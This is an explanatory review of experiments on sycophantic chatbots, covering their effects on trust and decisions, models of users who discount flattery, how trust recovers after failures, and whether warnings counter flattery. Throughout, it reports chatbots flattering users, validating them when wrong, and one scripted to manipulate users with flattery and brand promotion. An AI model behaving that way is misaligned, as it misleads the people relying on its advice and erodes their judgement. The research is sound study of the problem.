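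The experiment has several weaknesses. Carro excluded 70 of the 170 participants, some because they hadn't followed instructions and others because their agreeable chatbot had mistakenly given an accurate answer. Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated. The ordinary ChatGPT could help people find the answer, so they may have relied on it more because it was useful, regardless of what they thought of flattery.

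### Three weeks of agreement

All of these conversations took place in a single session, but people who use a chatbot for weeks might grow tired of its constant agreement or come to depend on it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

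People with the agreeable chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral or challenging ones, found the conversations more helpful, and felt more inclined to follow the advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. Other ratings, such as how certain people felt about their own view, stayed flat or declined slightly. The results show little sign that people learned to discount the agreement. Research on feedback would predict this, because advice about a friendship rarely has a correct answer to check it against.

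By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral chatbot, on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. They were no less intellectually humble and felt no more certain of their views than people with the neutral chatbot, but they felt more certain than people with the challenging one. If Ibrahim and colleagues had left out the neutral chatbot, as the studies of quarrels did, agreement would have seemed to make people more certain.

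In another experiment, the same team studied quarrels directly, with 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who used the agreeable chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The outcomes differ somewhat from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result suggests that the critical AI caused much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

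Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people have a short conversation with each of the three chatbots and choose which one to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objectivity. So people who want support and people who want a second opinion choose different advisors. The 54.6 percent is close to the 61 percent who picked the more agreeable advisor in Jaquiery's experiment with dots, although those participants chose between two advisors.

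### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann measured what people chose, and they included conditions with an ordinary chatbot and with no chatbot. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions involved real money, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how much to put into an investment fund. Others were hypothetical, such as whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation. Seven had a correct answer, such as the tax due on a given income.

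Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions straight away and others after talking for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The researchers designed the ordinary chatbot to resemble ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It tended to agree with users and flatter them on all 30 decisions, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, that share was 77 percent.

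Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. A conversation with the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The narrowing was at least marginally significant on ten of the decisions. Only one, how much to pay for coffee, showed a marginally significant widening. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. The narrowing didn't differ significantly between moral and other decisions, but the estimate for moral decisions alone was only 0.07 and could be due to chance, so the result is weak evidence about quarrels.

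With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap in choices was about the same as with no chatbot, so the extra sycophancy seems to have cancelled the benefit of the conversation. But users who leaned in opposite directions became more confident that the right choice lay on their own side, and the difference between them was 0.12 standard deviations larger than among people who had no chatbot. An experiment that recorded only choices would have missed this effect on confidence.

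Participants didn't prefer the extra sycophancy. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. They suggest that users don't want more sycophancy than ChatGPT already offers, though users may still like some.

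The narrowing surprised experts. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85 percent correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82 percent expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have made sycophancy seem more important than it was. Of the few experts who predicted a narrowing, nearly three quarters did so because they expected sycophancy to backfire. If they had been right, more sycophancy would have narrowed the gap further, but it narrowed the gap less.

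### A model of users who expect flattery

The AI gave users on both sides more considerations supporting their side than opposing it, yet it brought them closer together. Supporting and opposing considerations had roughly equal and opposite associations with people's choices, so users who took the AI's answers at face value should have moved apart. Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with the model mentioned earlier, in which users subtract the flattery they expect.

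Suppose one user leans toward putting $70 of a $100 budget into shares and another leans toward $30. The AI's evidence supports $50, but it shifts its advice $10 toward each user's view, suggesting $60 to the first and $40 to the second. Both users expect a $10 slant, so they infer that the evidence supports $50. If they give this evidence the same weight as their own opinion, they end up at $60 and $40, and the gap between them falls from $40 to $20.

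Now suppose that the AI shades its advice by $20 while the users still expect $10. It suggests $70 and $30, which they correct to $60 and $40, and they settle on $65 and $35. The gap falls only to $30. The same thing happens if the slant is $10 but the users are naive and expect none. In general,

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Here w is the weight that users give to the AI's evidence after correcting for the slant. A user who reasons well sets it at

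w = σ²(user) / (σ²(user) + σ²(AI) + σ²(slant))

The first variance measures how unsure the user is, the second how noisy the AI's evidence is, and the third how much the slant varies around what users expect. Because of this third variance, sycophancy hurts even users who are right about the slant on average. They can't tell exactly how much a particular chatbot is slanting its advice, so they should give the advice less weight.

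Under the formula, flattery drives people further apart only if the unexpected part of the slant exceeds half the original gap, or $20 in this example. For a naive user who leans toward $70, the AI would have to recommend more than $70. An AI that repeats the user's own figure doesn't change the choice, but a naive user will take the repetition as independent evidence and become more confident. This is roughly what happened with the more sycophantic chatbot.

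Frequent users are relevant to the model because they have had the most practice with chatbots and should know how much flattery to expect. The data seem consistent with this, since the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among the 1,029 participants who used AI at least weekly, but only by 0.10 among the 481 who used it less often. This is evidence against the worry that the heaviest users are the most easily misled.

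The difference may also arise because frequent users give AI advice more weight. They rated the conversations as considerably more useful, and a larger w also brings people closer together. Results from the more sycophantic chatbot can help separate the two explanations. If frequent users differ only in how much flattery they expect, the formula implies the same extra narrowing with either chatbot. If they differ in the weight they give the advice, the extra narrowing should vanish when the slant is large enough to cancel the benefit, because the weight then makes almost no difference to the gap. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap narrowed by about 0.03 in both groups, so the extra narrowing did vanish. The estimates are too rough to rule out either explanation, but they fit the second better. Conlon and Schwardmann infer from people's choices that people correct for flattery, and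 an experiment that asked users how much flattery they expected would be a more direct test.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Comparison | Model | Effect of the more agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Critical AI | GPT-4o | More trust and conviction, less willingness to make amends |
| Sun and Wang | Balanced AI | GPT-4o | More authentic without praise, less authentic with it |
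| Carro | Ordinary AI | ChatGPT in 2024 | Less trust and less reliance |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, critical or no AI | GPT-4o | Felt more understanding and helpful |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or no AI | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | Choices no closer together than without AI |

By including a group without a chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann could see that sycophancy cancelled a chatbot's benefit of bringing opposed users closer together. If they had tested only their two chatbots, they would have found that the more sycophantic one left opposed users about 0.18 standard deviations further apart, and might have concluded that sycophancy polarises people. The studies of quarrels had no group without a chatbot, so they can't show whether sycophancy did harm or only cancelled a benefit.

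*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025), a study of four highly polarised political issues, fits the same pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect on attitudes, while more openly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic ones sometimes shifted them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that one conversation with a sycophantic AI can make political views more extreme. Both descriptions can be true, because Conlon and Schwardmann report no effect only for standard models.

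The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. People may like a chatbot for making them feel understood without finding its advice more useful, as happened when they chose among three chatbots. They may also become more confident without changing their choice. Both studies that let people compare chatbots are consistent with a preference for moderate agreement. The chatbot that won 54.6 percent of the votes competed with one that challenged people and one whose replies the researchers had stripped of validating language. The chatbot that narrowly lost competed with one that already flattered its users.

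Agreement seems to increase trust until people notice it. Trust fell most clearly with a chatbot that endorsed every answer to a factual question and with one that combined agreement with compliments. Formal agreement and ordinary support over a quarrel had better effects on trust, although users couldn't tell how either chatbot would have treated somebody else. A small amount of flattery that passes for an honest opinion can therefore increase trust more than a large amount that doesn't.

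Most of these findings come from experiments with GPT-4o, which is old by the standards of late 2026. The exception also tested the newer GPT-5.2. The ordinary version of the chatbot brought people closer together with either model, and there was no reliable difference between the two. When instructed to be sycophantic, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by 0.09 standard deviations, but GPT-5.2 didn't narrow it. A newer model may be better at flattering people when instructed to, in which case experiments with GPT-4o understate what a developer could do today.

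Being able to check the answers probably also affects trust, but the evidence is limited. Trust rose in the studies of personal problems, where nobody could look up who was right, and fell most clearly in the factual quiz, among people who saw the correct answers. These studies also differed in topic, length and how blatant the agreement was. Only Carro compared people who were shown the correct answers with people who weren't, using groups of about 25 and just three questions. A longer version with a subtler chatbot would test whether ordinary users learn to discount agreement once they can see how often it is wrong.

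## How trust falls after an advisor fails and how far it returns

Participants in the factual quiz trusted the agreeable chatbot less after they saw the correct answers. The quiz ended after three questions, too soon to show whether their trust would return. Other experiments have followed people for longer after a partner kept their money, a job applicant faced an accusation or a machine made a mistake. How much trust returned depended largely on whether the failure looked like a lack of ability or a lack of honesty.

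### Whether trust is lost faster than it is gained

The best-known claim about lost trust, the asymmetry principle, comes from research on public attitudes to risk. It holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, and its usual source is *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). In that study, bad news about nuclear power affected people's self-reported trust far more than good news did. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

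Existing opinions may explain part of this, since people who already dislike an industry find bad news about it easier to believe. In two surveys reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), people's reactions to news depended both on how much they already trusted the industry and on whether the news was good or bad.

Surveys about industries are weak evidence of how trust in an advisor changes from one answer to the next. Yaniv and Kleinberger studied advisors directly and found that reputations form quickly but may be easier to lose than to gain, which is consistent with Slovic's principle. An agreeable chatbot can therefore earn a good reputation in its first few replies, before the user has caught a mistake.

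Experiments with robots have measured how trust changes after a robot helps, fails or refuses. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, asked 30 students to rate their trust in a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for them. Their average rating was 65.3 out of 100 beforehand. It rose by 11.2 points after a successful delivery and fell by 19.5 after a failed one. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Trust rose gradually to about 8 out of 10 while the robot helped, then dropped by more than 3 points when it refused a single request.

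These results look like Slovic's asymmetry, but trust was already high in both experiments, so it could fall further than it could rise. Participants may also have expected the robots to work, in which case they would have learned little from a success.

A large drop in trust after one failure can be reasonable, depending on the kind of failure. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, draw on an older theory of how people judge character. People assume that someone honest won't cheat in any situation, while someone dishonest will behave well when it benefits them. A dishonest act is therefore much stronger evidence about a person's honesty than an honest act. For ability, success is the stronger evidence, because people assume that skilled people sometimes do badly but unskilled people can't do well. In Kim and colleagues' example, someone who hits one home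 run is still considered a home run hitter despite later strikeouts, but someone who embezzles once is still considered an embezzler after years of good behaviour.

Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that honest advisors tell the truth 99 percent of the time and dishonest ones 80 percent. A dishonest advisor is then 20 times as likely to lie as an honest one, while an honest advisor is only about 1.24 times as likely to tell the truth. It takes about 14 true statements to make up for one lie. Suppose also that a skilled advisor solves a hard problem half the time and an unskilled one 5 percent of the time. A success multiplies the odds that the advisor is skilled by 10, and a failure only divides them by 1.9, so one success outweighs three failures. A failure on an easy problem, such as a chatbot getting the capital of Australia wrong, counts for much more.

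### Selfishness with and without lies

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested whether lying does more lasting damage to trust than selfishness alone. In the experiment, 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with an anonymous partner. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it on. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers secretly controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Participants who kept their money still learned what the partner would have done.

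The partner also sent half of the participants notes before the first two rounds, falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, some participants in each half received a promise that the partner would return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither. The table shows the estimates from the researchers' statistical model of how much each kind of message changed the chance that participants passed the money, in percentage points. The figures for promises and apologies are for partners who hadn't lied.

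| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies before rounds 1 and 2 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise before round 3 | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology before round 3 | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

The lies made no difference in round 3, when both groups had just seen the partner return nothing twice. The groups differed later, because good conduct restored trust in partners who had only been selfish but had much less effect when the partner had also lied. Based on the model's projected earnings, about 89 percent of people with a selfish but silent partner would eventually pass the money, compared with 52 percent of those with a lying one. An experiment that measured trust only once, right after the betrayal, would have missed this lasting effect of the lies.

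Without lies, the promise had an immediate effect, but it only sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. After lies, it raised passing in round 3 by only about 7 points. The apology had no detectable effect in either case.

Some of the lasting harm may have come from losing money rather than from the lie itself. The false promises made people 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money to their partner in round 2, so more of them lost it.

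Participants reported less trust in their partner than their behaviour suggested. In a final survey about the partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability, people who had received no messages rated the partner 3.48 out of 7 on average, and those who had received only lies gave 2.21. Even people who had not been lied to rated the partner below the middle of the scale, although they had gone back to cooperating.

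Schweitzer and colleagues point out that their design favoured the recovery of trust, because all participants saw their partner's good conduct whether or not they had passed the money. But a user who stops using a chatbot won't find out that it has improved.

### When an apology helps

The apology in this game may have failed because it was for the wrong kind of offence. Kim and colleagues showed 200 students a video of a job interview in which the recruiter mentioned that the applicant, an accountant, had been accused of understating a client's income on a tax return, either on purpose or because she didn't know the tax code. Depending on the version, she either took responsibility, apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

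In a second study, 444 students also read an official ruling that found her guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Accusation | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Willingness to hire after apology | Willingness to hire after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence, unproven | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty, unproven | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
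| Incompetence, ruled guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, ruled guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Dishonesty, ruled innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Kim and colleagues reason that an apology admits guilt but also signals that the person will do better. After a mistake, the signal helps more than the admission hurts, because one mistake does little harm to a reputation for competence. But admitting to one dishonest act is very damaging, and people put little faith in a promise of honesty from someone who has just confessed to cheating, whereas a denial at least leaves room for doubt.

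Admitting a mistake seems to repair trust in a person's integrity better than trust in their competence. When the applicant was accused of incompetence, apologizing mainly made her seem more honest. It did no more for her perceived competence than denying the charge (4.56 versus 4.46). In a pilot study with other students, her competence rating was 5.64 before that accusation and 2.68 right after it, so neither response fully restored it. Her integrity rating after the apology, however, matched its pilot level from before any accusation.

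Fuoli et al. describe the advantage of denial over apology for accusations of dishonesty as a consistent finding in experiments on trust between individuals. That advantage depends on uncertainty about guilt. Once the ruling had established her guilt, a denial did not improve her perceived integrity and made people less willing to hire her than an apology did. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) argues from two further experiments that silence is a poor response to both kinds of accusation. Like an apology, it does nothing to clear someone accused of dishonesty, and like a denial, it gives no sign that someone accused of incompetence will do better.

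A company whose chatbot flatters people would struggle to deny it for long, because anyone can ask the chatbot the same question from two opposing sides and compare the answers. If users saw the flattery as dishonest, the company would be in the same position as the guilty accountant, whose integrity rating stayed below 3 whatever she said.

The two sets of experiments differ in what they count as an apology. Kim and colleagues' accountant said the mistake wouldn't happen again, which Schweitzer and colleagues would call a promise. The apology in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiments expressed only regret. Much of the effect of the accountant's apology may therefore have come from the promise, though people in the money game soon relied on the other player's conduct instead.

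### Confident errors by an AI system

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) found that trust recovered little after an AI made a handful of mistakes, even though a machine's mistakes usually look like failures of competence, which people should find easier to forgive. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. For each one, they judged whether it was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

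The AI was normally right 70 percent of the time, and its confidence scores were higher when it was right. After the first ten questions, the researchers showed some participants a run of wrong answers with confidence scores of 70 to 100 percent.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
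| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

One error had no reliable effect. After five, bets dropped and hadn't recovered by the end, even though the confidence scores were informative again for 45 more questions. Errors beyond the fifth didn't lower bets further, though they continued to lower winnings.

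Participants' judgment recovered better than their bets did. After question 40, those who had seen five errors could tell whether the AI was right with 90 percent accuracy, close to the 92 percent accuracy of those who had seen none. They could use the confidence scores again but still hesitated to bet on them, and they won about a quarter less over the later questions. The bets don't measure trust in the AI's answers alone, because participants could also bet that an answer was wrong. The session took less than seven minutes on average, so the experiment can't show whether the caution would have lasted until the next day.

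Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were all in trivia or all in mathematics, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Users who trust a chatbot on code may also trust it about a family quarrel, and this result suggests that distrust can spread in the same way. Users who catch a chatbot confidently approving buggy code may take its advice about the quarrel less seriously.

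In another condition, the AI gave five correct answers with very low confidence. Participants lowered their bets less than they did after confident errors, but they then won almost as little per question (4.2 cents, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 when the AI did neither). A developer who tries to stop a chatbot's flattery by making it express low confidence in every answer may therefore leave users about as badly off as confident errors would.

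### Apologies and explanations from robots

After each failure, Naderi and colleagues' robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. When the robot failed to deliver the bricks, trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44 percent of the loss. On a second task, counting bricks, trust recovered 38 percent of the loss after the apology.

The apology restored the robot's perceived warmth more fully than its perceived competence. After the failed delivery, warmth ratings returned to the high 70s, above where they had started, while competence ratings rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. An apology also did little for perceived competence in the accountant's case. However, every participant received the robot's apology, so part of the recovery may have come from answering the same questions again after the shock of the failure had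 passed.

Webb and colleagues did include a comparison. Halfway through their game, the robot wouldn't come to help with a fire. It told half the players "I'm busy" and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first.

| Experiment | Before failure | After failure | Later | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naderi and colleagues, delivering bricks (0–100) | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
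| Naderi and colleagues, counting bricks (0–100) | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |
| Webb and colleagues, no explanation (1–10) | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Webb and colleagues, explanation (1–10) | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but players who received it then regained almost all they had lost, while those who received no explanation regained only about half. As in the money game, the difference appeared some time after the breach. Each group had only 19 people, so the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Scores on a longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, also fell by nearly the same amount in both groups (5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without).

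Webb and colleagues chose a refusal because it makes people doubt a robot's commitment to the team as well as its ability. Their result suggests that trust can survive an apparent failure of integrity if the robot turns out to have had a good reason, but a flattering chatbot will rarely have one. The developer could blame the training process. Webb and colleagues mention an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot regained the most trust by blaming outside factors and the least by admitting a failure of integrity. But users may not accept training as an outside factor, since the developer controlled it.

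### A chatbot that corrects itself

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) studied a friendly chatbot called Drew that made small talk with users and then told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, users received a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page. The researchers recruited 120 people and, judging from their statistics, analysed data from 102.

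| Source of correction | Fall in false belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All figures are on seven-point scales. The corrections changed the false belief about equally well, but users rated Drew higher when it had corrected itself. Several took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, and some thought it showed Drew was learning.

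Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility while outside correction damaged it. The ratings fit this conclusion but don't establish it, because users rated Drew only once and everyone received a correction. Self-correction might instead have raised Drew's credibility.

A sycophantic chatbot could gain from this reaction without deserving it. A chatbot that switches from "Canberra" to "Sydney" when a user objects also appears to be admitting a mistake. Drew raised its error without prompting and argued against what the user now believed, whereas the sycophantic chatbot only tells the user what they want to hear. Sen and Lee didn't test whether users can tell the two apart, but a user who still believes in "Sydney" has no reason to doubt the admission.

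### Whether flattery looks like incompetence or dishonesty

Someone who discovers that a chatbot praised a bad business plan might conclude that it is a poor judge of business plans or that it tells people what they want to hear. Kim and colleagues' participants reacted very differently to the same incorrect tax return depending on the reason for it, so the explanation users settle on could greatly affect their trust in the chatbot.

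If users see flattery as a technical fault, better answers should restore trust fairly quickly. In the earlier example of two-option questions, the user is right 70 percent of the time and an independent chatbot 80 percent. Suppose the user is now 90 percent sure that the chatbot echoes them nine times in ten, and sees a 10 percent chance that it answers independently. The echoing chatbot would object to about 4 percent of the user's answers and the independent one to 38 percent. One objection therefore multiplies the odds of independence by 10 and makes the user 53 percent sure of it, and a second straight afterwards makes them 92 percent sure. Each agreement in between would lower the odds by 36 percent, but a chatbot that really had become independent would still usually win this user back within about ten questions.

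If users see flattery as dishonesty, they may suspect that the chatbot now objects for show. Unless they check its objections, they can't distinguish it from an independent chatbot that objects equally often, so no number of objections would restore their trust. Checking would help because an independent chatbot's objections would be right about 63 percent of the time, compared with only 30 percent for objections made at random. Users can't check objections on a question about a family quarrel, so their suspicion could last indefinitely.

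No experiment described so far asked users directly which explanation they believed, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Drew's friendliness made its factual error look deliberate to one of Sen and Lee's participants, who decided after Dr. Kerry's correction that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a wish to lie. Others saw the same kind of error as an honest mistake, at least when Drew made the correction.

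Participants' comments also differed between two of the earlier experiments on agreeable AI. People who took the factual quiz complained that the chatbot was unreliable and inaccurate, while people who discussed driverless cars with the complimentary, agreeing chatbot questioned its sincerity. The subject may explain the difference. A chatbot that agrees with a wrong date makes a visible mistake, which the user can blame on poor ability. Agreeing with an opinion involves no such mistake, so a user who becomes suspicious wonders about the motive instead. If so, flattery about personal matters is the hardest to detect and does the most lasting damage once detected.

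Users could favor either explanation depending on what the chatbot said beforehand. In the money game, the lasting harm to trust followed broken promises, and a chatbot makes a similar promise when it introduces praise as its honest opinion. A user who later learns that the praise was automatic discovers that the chatbot made a false statement about itself as well as misjudging the business plan.

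## What happens when the flattery is exposed

Users who are warned about a chatbot's flattery before a conversation can doubt each reply as it arrives. If they find out only afterwards, they have to undo the effect of replies they believed at the time, and may already have acted on them. Most of the direct evidence concerns warnings.

### A warning above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk to a version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel of their own. As in Cheng and colleagues' earlier live chats, the researchers told the chatbot to take the user's side. The groups differed only in the banner that stayed above the conversation for all eight rounds. One group had no banner, and another had one that identified the chatbot as AI. A third group's banner added, "It may agree with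 and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner also included a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table compares the two groups that read about sycophancy with the group that had no banner. The differences are in standard deviations.

| Rating after the conversation | Warning of sycophancy | Warning of sycophancy and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
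| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity of the chatbot | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the differences in the first four rows are statistically reliable, and even those are small. A drop of 0.18 puts the average person who read the warning at about the 43rd percentile of those who didn't. The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any rating.

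Moral trust fell somewhat more than performance trust, which suggests that participants took the warning to be more about the chatbot's honesty than its ability. They still felt just as understood, validated and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work partly through these feelings, which a factual warning doesn't change. They also suggest that people may accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that they are being flattered themselves.

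The results are weaker evidence of a gap between trust and influence than the paper's title implies. Participants' belief that they were right fell by an estimated amount nearly as large as the fall in performance trust, and the researchers didn't report a test of whether the two differ. The data are compatible with the warnings reducing that belief by as much as 0.19 or 0.20, which is above the 0.15 threshold the researchers had set in advance for an effect large enough to matter. The evidence on making amends is firmer, at least for the longer warning, where the largest improvement compatible with the data is 0.09, below that threshold.

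The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much the flattery would have influenced participants without a warning. In the earlier experiment with 1,099 people, users blamed the other person no more after one conversation with an agreeable chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. If the same was true here, the warnings may have failed to change participants' views of the quarrel because the flattery hadn't changed them much either. Nobody can check this against participants' earlier opinions, because the researchers asked how right they felt only after the conversation.

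Some participants may have lowered their trust ratings because they came to doubt the chatbot, and others because a banner on the same screen had just told them it was biased.

A second experiment gives some support to the finding about influence. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) as showing that warning labels don't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

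California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. A New York bill, S9051B, would stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. California's notice may help users who believe a person is replying, but the banner experiment gives no reason to expect it to protect anyone from flattery, since the equivalent banner didn't even lower trust.

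### Warnings that did reduce influence

Warnings can work well when an AI argues against the user. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on housing policy or another political question, then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The chatbot argued against people with a clear opinion and took a random side with those near the middle of the scale. Some participants first read that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively.

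The warning reduced the change in participants' attitudes by 48 percent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60. This was a modest reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance.

In this study, a warning reduced the chatbot's influence with no detectable loss of trust. The study of quarrels found the reverse, since the warning there lowered trust but did not detectably reduce influence. The measures differ, because Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in AI in general rather than in the chatbot that had just tried to persuade people. But the direction of the advice probably matters more. People like to keep their own opinions, and they can do so when they discount a chatbot that argues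 against them. When they discount one that agrees with them, they have to give up some of their confidence.

Even a perfect warning about flattery could only remove the confidence that the flattery added. In the two-option example, a user who learns that a supposedly independent chatbot always echoes them should go from being 90 percent sure back to 70. They have no reason to go below 70, so a user who was wrong before the conversation will probably still be wrong after it. Someone who already thought that walking out on a sister was justified would need a reason to reconsider that a warning banner doesn't provide, such as hearing her side.

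The timing of a warning may also matter. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to use manipulative tactics, including flattery, promotion of particular brands and claims to have human feelings. A separate program monitored the conversation and, for some participants, displayed an alert when it detected one of the tactics. Others only read about the tactics beforehand.

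Participants who received no help followed 71.7 percent of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them toward. Alerts during the conversation reduced this to 53.7 percent. When the alert also required a written response, participants followed 63.0 percent, which was not reliably different from either other group. Reading about the tactics beforehand made no significant difference. However, with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

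An alert about a particular reply is harder to dismiss as applying only to other people than a banner about what a chatbot "may" do. Yet the alerts didn't make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one, with or without alerts. Participants flagged only 4 percent of the sycophantic replies and followed 77 percent of the recommendations that came with them, the highest rate for any tactic. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. Because the alerts covered five tactics, the overall fall in compliance doesn't show how well they worked against flattery.

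### Why influence can outlast trust

Users who discover flattery after a conversation face a problem that psychologists studied long before chatbots. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave people false feedback about their own ability and then told them it was false. Participants tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. The researchers had decided in advance which participants would be told they had done well and which badly. The first experiment had 60 high school students and the second had 144 undergraduates, all of them women.

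After the researchers explained that the scores were predetermined and unrelated to performance, participants who had "succeeded" still thought they were better at the task than those who had "failed". According to a later summary by two of the same researchers, participants understood and accepted the explanation, but the false scores still strongly affected how they rated their ability and predicted their future results. In the second experiment, observers who watched the feedback and overheard the debriefing also held on to their first impressions of the participants.

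These participants were in much the same position as a user who later discovers that an AI's praise was automatic. After the debriefing, they had no reason to believe their scores and apparently no longer did. A survey asking only whether they trusted the feedback would have suggested that the debriefing had worked, even though much of the feedback's effect on how they rated their own ability remained.

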